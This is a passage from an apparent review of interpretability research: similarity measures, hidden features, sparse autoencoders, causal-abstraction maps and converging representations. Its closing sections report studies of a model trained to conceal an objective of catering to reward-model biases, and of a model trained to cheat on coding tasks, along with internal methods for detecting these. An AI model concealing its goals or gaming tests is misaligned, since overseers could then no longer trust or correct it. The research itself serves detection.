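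The researchers then examined the two networks that Zhong's group released. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a group of units, and the points formed the same disc. They found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks with either kind of attention. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, kept all four coordinates.

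This argument makes the disputed inference from shared representations to a shared algorithm. It is stronger than most such arguments because it rests on a formula for what each unit computes, not just on a measure of similarity. Still, Zhong's group measured clear differences between the same two networks' final scores (0.17 against 0.85 in one test), and anyone who says the networks run one algorithm has to explain these differences. Even if training never produces the clock solution, the mathematics shows that two procedures can start from the same representations and both give correct answers.

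### Features that are easy to miss

A network may also depend on a representation that standard analyses hardly detect. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of binary strings. The easy property could be determined from a weighted sum of the digits, while the hard one required a highly nonlinear function. The network reported both without error on new strings.

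The researchers examined the last hidden layer, from which the network computes both answers using the same simple kind of calculation. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, and the hard one about 5%. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear clusters for the easy feature but no visible structure for the hard one.

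This skews similarity analysis, which gives more weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a network represents an easy feature e and a hard feature h, each either 1 or −1, as the pair (3.16e, h). The easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, as in the experiment, but a later layer can still read both perfectly from the signs of the two numbers. We can compare this network with one that represents only e and one that represents only h, using four inputs that cover every combination of e and h.

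| Comparison | Linear CKA | Tasks in common |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, and the easy one only | 0.995 | The easy task |
| Both features, and the hard one only | 0.10 | The hard task |

The network shares one task with each of the other two, but judging by the scores, it looks nearly identical to one and almost unrelated to the other. Lampinen and his co-authors found the same pattern in trained networks, where those that had learned an easy and a hard task looked very similar to those that had learned only the easy one. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on several easy tasks, even though the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks at all.

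The imbalance has at least two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A second cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. To compute exclusive-or, for example, a network can draw the boundaries between inputs in more than one way, and each way discards different information. A large network may mix several of these, which spreads the feature over many directions.

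Both features passed the two tests for a representation. The hard feature is difficult to find because researchers generally choose what to intervene on by looking at the directions that stand out. An intervention can therefore confirm that a prominent feature matters without revealing a less prominent one. A strong intervention may even mask the contribution of other features and make the prominent one seem like the whole mechanism. Ignoring variance wouldn't help, because most of the remaining directions have no effect on the answers.

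### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and his co-authors use homomorphic encryption to show how little of a computation can be visible in the representations. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result that, when decrypted, matches what the same step would have produced from the original data.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a binary digit m, we compute

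m + 2r + 101q,

where r is a small whole number and q is any whole number, and we choose both afresh each time. To decrypt, we divide by 101, take the remainder, and check whether it is odd (1) or even (0). With r = 3 and q = 7, the digit 1 becomes 714. With r = 2 and q = 12, the digit 1 becomes 1,217.

| Calculation on the encrypted numbers | Result | Remainder on division by 101 | Decrypted digit | Operation on the original digits |
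|---|---|---|---|---|
| 714 + 1,217 | 1,931 | 12 | 0 | Exclusive-or of 1 and 1 |
| 714 × 1,217 | 868,938 | 35 | 1 | "And" of 1 and 1 |

Computers can build any calculation from these two operations. The system would be carrying out an orderly computation on the digit, but someone who saw only the encrypted numbers would have little reason to think that 714 and 1,217 stand for the same digit, and a linear probe couldn't read the digit from them.

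The example shows that a system doesn't need easily readable representations. But it is also a problem for the view that an interpretation must recover the algorithm. An observer without the key can follow every addition and multiplication of the encrypted numbers and still not know that the system is computing "and", because nobody can say what the steps accomplish without knowing what the numbers stand for.

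Ordinary training probably won't produce this kind of encryption. Lampinen et al. note that it is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push networks and brains towards simpler formats.

The paper also doesn't conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy feature did affect the network's answers, and the network that learned both tasks resembled the easy-only network because the two shared part of their computation. But the analysis can't guarantee a complete account, because researchers may study what is easiest to detect and overlook the rest. The paper recommends describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, then checking which parts of it the known representations account for. In the paper's small network, this would quickly reveal that something else must be producing the answers to the hard task. Listing all the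 behaviour that needs explaining is much harder for a language model.

### Changing the representations and keeping the outputs

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out mathematically how far representations and outputs can vary independently in a linear network with one hidden layer. The hidden representation of an input x is h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h. Let Q be any table of numbers that has an inverse. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the output is

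W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before, but the hidden representation is now Qh. If Q stretches some directions more than others, the distances between representations change, as they did between networks A and D in the example with the cat and the truck. The next layer can undo the stretching, so nobody could detect it from the outputs.

To show how much freedom this leaves, the researchers took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made its hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant. The network still gave the correct answers, but the similarities among its representations didn't reflect the hierarchy at all. Conversely, changing only W₂ can change the network's function while leaving every hidden representation as it was.

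They then moved networks at random through the weights that solve a given task perfectly. In the least constrained solutions, the results of similarity analysis fluctuated unpredictably, even between two networks that computed the same function. But if the hidden activations and the output weights are as small as the task allows, the training data determine all the similarities among the representations.

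A need for robustness to noise in the weights, but not in the input, could push a network towards these compact solutions. In the smallest possible case, a network has to output its input and has two weights whose product must be 1, such as 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Random noise in the input has the same effect on both networks, because they compute the same function. But if noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each weight, the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about 0.02 with the balanced weights and 1.00 with the unbalanced ones, because the large weight multiplies the noise in the small one.

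Braun and colleagues prove more generally that noise in the weights favours solutions whose representations reflect the task, but that neither noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data does. A researcher therefore can't infer from a network's accuracy that its representations will reveal what it computes.

Nonlinear networks can also change their hidden activations without changing their outputs. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predictions on the whole training set stayed the same. They also added units whose outgoing weights were zero, which changed the similarity scores but not the output. These units would fail the causal test for a representation. Stretching is a more serious problem because the stretched activations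 still cause the network's answers.

The researchers produced the elephants by deliberately altering the digit network. Before that, the network had started from small random weights and developed representations that reflected the task. Braun and colleagues point to a large body of work suggesting that gradient descent tends to favour solutions with such properties. So similarity analysis may often work in practice because of how people train networks, and an interpreter who relies on it may need to know something about the training.

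Conversely, recurrent networks can have representations that look different but perform the same computation. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, passing its state from each step to the next. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and co-authors trained thousands of these networks, with several architectures, on simple tasks drawn from neuroscience. The geometry of the representations varied greatly between architectures, so the usual similarity measures suggested large differences. But the states in which the networks settled, and the way they moved between those states, often had the same structure.

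For instance, a network that has to remember whether the last signal was "up" or "down" needs two stable states and a way for each signal to switch it to the right one. Two architectures can have the same states and switches even if they put the states in very different places. A description of the states and switches is close to an algorithm, and here it carries over between networks better than the distances between the states do.

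### A proof that links similarity to interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) prove a seemingly opposite result: similarity between two models' representations can limit how different their interpretations are, without anyone having to state the interpretations. An interpretation here is a simple causal model that is a causal abstraction of the network. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

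Their method creates variants of each of two models by altering components that play no part in the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then repeatedly checks whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer about half the time, giving a score near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

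They tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built networks for six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against one another. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while sorting and counting algorithms scored 0.01.

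Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. Sun and Toneva used the circuits from the earlier studies to make the variants, so their method still requires researchers to find a circuit, though not to explain what it does.

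Their theorem gives an upper and a lower limit on the distance D between two interpretations. If R is the distance between the two models' representations, then

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + R + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (R − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

The other terms come from the definitions and assumptions:

- κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the networks that implement each interpretation can differ among themselves.
- δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors in predicting each layer's representation from the model's output, and the output from the representation, with linear maps that don't stretch anything.
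- Δ limits how far the two models' outputs may differ on the task.
- L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the representations.
- ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the representations. The theorem assumes that the distance between two implementations depends only on these parts.

Suppose two models have identical representations (R = 0) and every error term is 0. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0.5, the upper limit still allows the interpretations to differ by 1. Identical representations guarantee identical interpretations only if the implementations of each interpretation also cannot differ from one another.

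The condition on δ is even more restrictive. If δ is 0, one map takes the representations to the outputs and another takes the outputs back, and neither increases any distance. Every layer must therefore keep any two inputs exactly as far apart as the outputs do. We would learn nothing from the relational structure inside such a network that we couldn't learn from its outputs. Representations that differ from the outputs in an interesting way make δ larger, which loosens the limits.

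For this reason, the theorem doesn't contradict the counterexamples. The elephant-shaped representations don't preserve the distances between outputs, so they have a large δ. In modular addition, a + b alone doesn't determine a, so the circle for a also fails the condition. The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of the hard feature. It measures distance by the size of an error, and a change to a feature with 5% of the variance produces only a small error, however much the behaviour depends on that feature.

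Sun and Toneva also define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that a definition without one leads to absurd results. We therefore can't use their method to determine whether the clock and pizza solutions are the same algorithm until we decide whether the interpretation should include the step that distinguishes them, multiplying or averaging.

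## Do different analyses and different networks yield one description?

Two researchers may describe the same network differently because one leaves out more detail, as with the clock and pizza solutions to modular addition. Both descriptions can then be correct. Incompatible conclusions from researchers who work at the same level of detail and apply the same standard of evidence are more worrying, because the findings may then depend on the researchers' choices as much as on the network.

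### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

Many researchers hoped that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary would find the basic features a language model uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list of features canonical if it is unique (there is only one such list), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features is a combination of simpler ones). They tested whether sparse autoencoders find such a list, mainly using eight autoencoders for the same layer of the smallest GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

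The first method, SAE stitching, adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures whether the smaller autoencoder then reconstructs the model's activations more accurately. Adding a feature usually helped when its direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. When the direction was close to an existing one, adding the feature usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information now appeared twice. Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

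Training larger autoencoders may not solve this problem, because larger dictionaries also contain features that combine simpler ones. Leask and his co-authors imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one could have nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even if the model represents colour and shape separately, because activating a single "blue square" feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating separate features for "blue" and "square".

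The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given explanations of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary autoencoders of about the same size. But they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so we can't treat the larger dictionary as just combinations of these parts.

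"Einstein" is therefore a single feature in one dictionary and a combination of several in another. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and didn't test very large autoencoders, and they leave open whether some other method could find canonical features. For now, they recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This advice is reasonable for steering a model, but it doesn't help with listing the model's own concepts, as Chalmers's thought logging would require.

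Features also vary with the random seed, which Barez and colleagues list among the known problems with sparse autoencoders. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that the subspaces these features occupy are more reproducible than the features themselves. For example, one dictionary might use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The two dictionaries share no direction but span the same plane. Researchers could agree that some information lies in this plane without agreeing on how to divide it into features.

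### Counting the explanations of one small network

Algorithms have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and his co-authors trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

Méloux's group began by deleting units and connections in every combination, and found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A unit can have more than one interpretation because the researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". For example, if a unit adds the two inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if any value above 0 counts as on, and "and" if only 2 does. The group accepted an interpretation only if each unit's gate followed from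 the gates of the units that fed into it. Even so, the circuits had about 536 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, proposing two algorithms and then using interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's activations.

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700.

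These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and his co-authors count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but many users of an explanation wouldn't mind that difference. Their test for circuits is also lenient, because a circuit can pass by working with the rest of the network removed, even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. However, the interchange interventions used the intact network and still failed to single out one algorithm.

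We also don't know how far the result applies to language models. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had fewer spare parts. A large language model performs many tasks, so it might have fewer explanations for the same reason. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Méloux's group argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models must show why.

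### How a complicated map can make any algorithm fit

An interchange intervention depends on a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

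- Somebody could in principle list all the possible inputs, as with sentences or digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network computes exclusive-or, and we claim that it first computes "or" and "and", then answers 1 if "or" is on and "and" is off. For the input 0, 0, both are off. If we switch "or" on, our algorithm changes its answer to 1. The table only has to translate this change into some pattern of activations from which the network also answers 1, even if that pattern never occurs in normal use. We can fill in the whole table this way, whether or not anything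 in the network corresponds to "or". We have then learned nothing about how the network works, because the algorithm is in our table.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a second neural network as the map and returned to the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares the pairs fitted much less well in the third layer, as Geiger's group had found. The same algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer with complicated maps, and scored over 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

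They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which, for example, Kristi gives something to Juana and the model has to supply Juana's name. The proposed algorithm, which uses the order in which the names appear, fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, although these models could not do the task.

The score was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the data used to fit the map. In the task with two pairs, the algorithm that represents only the first object never scored much above 50%, even with a complicated map, though the researchers think a larger map would have succeeded. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited set of examples or that it will work on new ones.

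### What the restriction to linear maps assumes

Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. This seems to help, since in the largest Pythia model that Sutter's group tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complicated map scored almost perfectly from the start.

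But a linear map can find a variable only if the network represents it along directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks do this in general, though there is evidence that some concepts are exceptions. If a linear search fails, the network may not run the proposed algorithm, or it may run the algorithm on variables represented in some other way. In the homomorphic encryption example, a linear map would miss the digit even though the computer was operating on it correctly.

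Sutter and his co-authors call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss the algorithm a network runs, but with unrestricted maps they can find one it doesn't run. Researchers faced the same difficulty in an earlier debate about probes that memorise a property, and they never agreed on a limit for a probe's complexity.

This matters for anyone who hopes to recover a network's algorithm without first settling how it represents things. They need a map to test the algorithm, and they can't choose one without assuming something about the representations. Sutter's group recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they think researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do this.

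### Whether networks converge on the same representations

If separately trained networks arrived at the same representations, this would be some evidence that the representations don't depend on arbitrary choices. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and it compares images and sentences to different shadows of the same events.

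To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each picture, they found the *k* pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and then did the same with the captions in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

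alignment = (average number of shared neighbours) / *k*.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks agreed more with one another than weaker ones did. But the highest score between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of 1. If we compared ten neighbours for each of 1,000 pictures, a score of 0.16 would mean that two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten, while unrelated models would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

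They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are suitable for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically that some learning methods would converge in an idealised world. These methods learn which observations tend to occur together, and the similarity between the representations of *a* and *b* approaches

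log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing both close together. If cups and saucers each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the first term is log(0.05/0.01), or about 1.6. If they appeared together only by chance, in 1% of scenes, it would be 0. When every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so both kinds of model should learn the same similarities.

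Real pictures and descriptions don't match this neatly. Huh and his co-authors point out that words can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to draw. As they expected, more detailed captions increased the agreement. They also warn that AI developers tend to prefer systems that resemble people, which could make models similar for reasons unrelated to reality.

### How much of the agreement survives better controls

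*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, because measures such as linear CKA can be high by chance when a layer has many units and the experimenter tests few inputs. With only two inputs, linear CKA is always 1, because each network has just one distance to compare. The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

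The researchers corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the data so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption. They recalculated the similarity after each shuffle and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling could readily produce. If the original study had reported the best match among all the layers, they also took the best match after each shuffle.

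After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall structure. Vision and language models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which items are close neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It reports that agreement about relations also remains at the global scale after the correction and generally increases with model capacity, but weakens substantially as distances are compared more strictly.

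| Kind of agreement | Gröger and colleagues | *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* |
|---|---|---|
| Which items are close neighbours | Survives | Survives |
| Overall structure | Trend largely disappears | Relations survive |
| Exact distances | Local distances don't agree | Agreement weakens substantially |

Two models can represent the same relations even when their distances differ. Suppose one model places a cat 1 unit from a dog and 3 from a car, and another places it 2 units from the dog and 10 from the car. Both represent the cat as closer to the dog, though the distances don't match even if we rescale them. Both re-tests are compatible with this loose agreement among neighbours, but their results differ on how far it extends across the whole space.

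Even robust agreement between networks wouldn't show that they had found the structure of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that independently trained models align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events because such a distribution isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations, and that a stronger hypothesis would have to consider how models use their representations in tasks. These objections matter less for interpretability than for the Platonic hypothesis, because researchers could use a structure that many networks share even if they couldn't explain why the networks share it.

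### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful. Méloux's group compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms. The two formulations use different basic quantities but give the same predictions. The comparison is reassuring only if rival explanations of a network also agree on untested inputs, and researchers often can't check that for a language model.

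Otherwise, researchers have to demand more of an explanation. They could prefer the smallest circuit, but in Méloux's experiments this still left more than one candidate, and having one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a circuit that gives an entirely different account. It would be better to require evidence that the parts an explanation omits make no difference to the behaviour. Sutter's results also suggest testing a map on cases unlike those used to fit it, since a map that fails on new names has probably memorised the old ones.

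Hu and colleagues think the field needs general rules for moving from an observation to a claim about mechanism, and they propose some based on the history of neuroscience. Under these rules, researchers should treat their choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis, and ask how much a finding depends on the way they measured it. After showing that a network uses some information, they still have to find out what each component does with it and how the components depend on one another.

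Interventions can mislead researchers about what a part of a network normally does. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption came partly from disturbing other regions. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention component from a language model, later components may partly compensate, so the change in the output doesn't measure the component's normal contribution.

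Combining interventions can sometimes decide between rival accounts. In mice, both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the animal's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't return before the mouse had to move. Together, these results suggest that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown on its own.

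Hu and his co-authors recommend repeating an analysis on other versions of the network to see which parts of the explanation stay the same. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Sun and Toneva hope to use such consistency to interpret a small model in place of a large one, such as a Pythia model with 160 million parameters instead of one with 2.8 billion.

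These rules would eliminate many weak explanations but might leave more than one. Consistent results can also come from the method. Every sparse autoencoder favours sparsity to some degree, so a "blue square" feature might appear in run after run even if the model represented colour and shape separately.

### Why algorithms are worse affected

Both kinds of description depend on the analyst's choices, but an algorithm depends on more of them. Researchers who propose an algorithm must decide which activations stand for which values, so any uncertainty about the representations also affects the algorithm. They must then choose among the steps that could connect those values. In Méloux's network, even a fixed circuit allowed hundreds of interpretations.

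Sutter's result is also a problem for claims about individual representations. The variables in those experiments passed both tests for a representation, and with a complicated enough map, almost anything could pass. The claim that a network represents honesty, or the state of an Othello board, therefore depends on the map or probe being simple.

Relational structure depends less on the choice of analysis, because researchers can calculate which inputs a network treats as similar directly from its activations, without a dictionary or a map. They still have to choose the inputs and the measure of similarity, and the dispute over global convergence shows how much the measure matters. But the relations are stable partly because they leave out what the representations are about and what the network does with them. To learn either of these, researchers have to make some of the choices that lead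 to different descriptions.

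## What each kind of understanding has let people predict or change

A description of a model can be useful without being the only correct one. For example, two researchers might divide a model's representations into different features and both still be able to tell when it is lying. We can therefore also compare the positions by what each kind of understanding has let people do.

Interpreting a model may let researchers detect what it represents, change what it does, or predict what it will do in untested conditions. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, researchers may be able to detect dishonesty from a model's activations but not remove it, or remove it without knowing when it would have appeared.

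### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic trained a language model to have an objective and conceal it, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The model had learned that reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, share certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Its objective was to cater to these biases, and it hid this from users. Some teams could look inside the model, and others could only question it.

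The experiment comes closest to a direct comparison of behaviour, internals and training data, but the data make its result hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, praises the experiment and counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. It also notes that a small fraction of the documents given to the researchers were obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, and the DeepMind team doubts that this would work on a model with a real hidden goal. If an internal tool leads a team to a document that reveals the objective, the team's success depends largely on that document being in the data.

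Knowing the training data can clearly help when the data explicitly state what the model learned. Neither the flawed code that caused emergent misalignment nor the number lists that gave a model a preference for owls did this, so a text search of either dataset would not have revealed what the model learned.

### Chess concepts taught by example

The best evidence that people can learn from representations without an algorithm comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't already have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

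They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the activation space of one layer, and found it by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints for that concept,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. The constraints may concern a single position or a sequence of positions. To take an invented example, suppose the activations differ by (2, 1) when the concept is present, and the constraint requires v · (2, 1) to be at least 2. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both satisfy it, but their totals are 1 and 1.2, so the method prefers (1, 0). This is meant to remove anything the concept doesn't need.

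The researchers kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI agent could learn and use in a task. They turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen and starts to regroup its pieces on the other side.

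After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves it would choose. Schut and colleagues relied on the players to generalise from examples, without giving them AlphaZero's algorithm or describing the concepts in words. The grandmasters therefore gained some ability to predict AlphaZero, at least in positions where one of these concepts applied.

The improvement alone doesn't show how much came from the chosen concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style of play. The researchers also used AlphaZero's search to find the concepts, because the network and the search contribute differently to its choice of move. They needed a rough idea of how the system worked to know where to look for the concepts, although the players didn't need an explanation of the algorithm.

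### Words that a model is disposed to say

Language models can put their representations to use more directly than a chess program, because they can talk about them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked in Anthropic's Claude models for representations of things a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

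J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation vector at that layer and h_final is the final vector, from which the model chooses a word. They averaged over 1,000 prompts and over effects on both the present word and later ones. To read an activation vector, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual final step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. They call this the Jacobian lens.

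Averaging over contexts separates a general disposition from an effect that depends on the context. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another, its average effect is 0. A direction that raises the score by 1 in both contexts has an average effect of 1, and only this second direction counts as a disposition to say "spider".

The lens gives each word its own direction at each layer. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Someone who started with the directions that explain the most variance could easily miss them, just as they could miss the hard feature in Lampinen's small network.

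One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the vector's "spider" and "ant" components, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. If the two words had the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for instance, the swap would change the activations (3, 0.5, 2) to (0.5, 3, 2).

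On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test whether the lens directions were special, the researchers also found representations of the middle step without using the lens. They split each representation into a part that lens directions could describe, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

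| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part that lens directions could describe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the effect therefore came from the small part. The remainder worked mainly by changing the lens directions in later layers.

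The same representation can also matter for one task and not for another. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The result of a causal test on a representation therefore depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures.

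Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position had similarly selective effects. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly affected tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Removal harmed the model's mathematics less when the model could write out its working.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that people are conscious of information when many processes in the brain can use it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two of the theory's developers discuss how far the comparison with language models holds. They regard the method as important for interpretability whether or not it tells us anything about consciousness. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports independently replicating some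 of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

These results mostly support the study of representations, but they also reveal part of an algorithm. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. This shows the order of the steps but not how the model adds or multiplies. Researchers didn't need to know that to carry out the swaps.

### Detecting what a model leaves unsaid

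Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to Marks's model with the hidden objective. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the objective. The logit lens, an older method that applies the model's final step directly to earlier layers, showed neither word in the model with the objective. The clue came from the model's internals, so finding it didn't require searching the training data.

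But the researchers already knew the objective, so they could check for the right words. A team that didn't know it would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among more ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat". Even then, the team would not have known whether the model's objective was to exploit a bias or avoid one, which is the limit Chalmers saw in lists of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how the model combines the words.

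They found an earlier warning sign in a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The group first trained it on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat, then on the coding tasks. When the model had been trained only on the documents, words such as "fake" and "secretly" already appeared in the lens as it began to answer ordinary coding requests. They became more frequent after the model had learned to cheat. Such words could help predict misbehaviour from a partly trained model, but the model may also just have been representing the subject of the documents.

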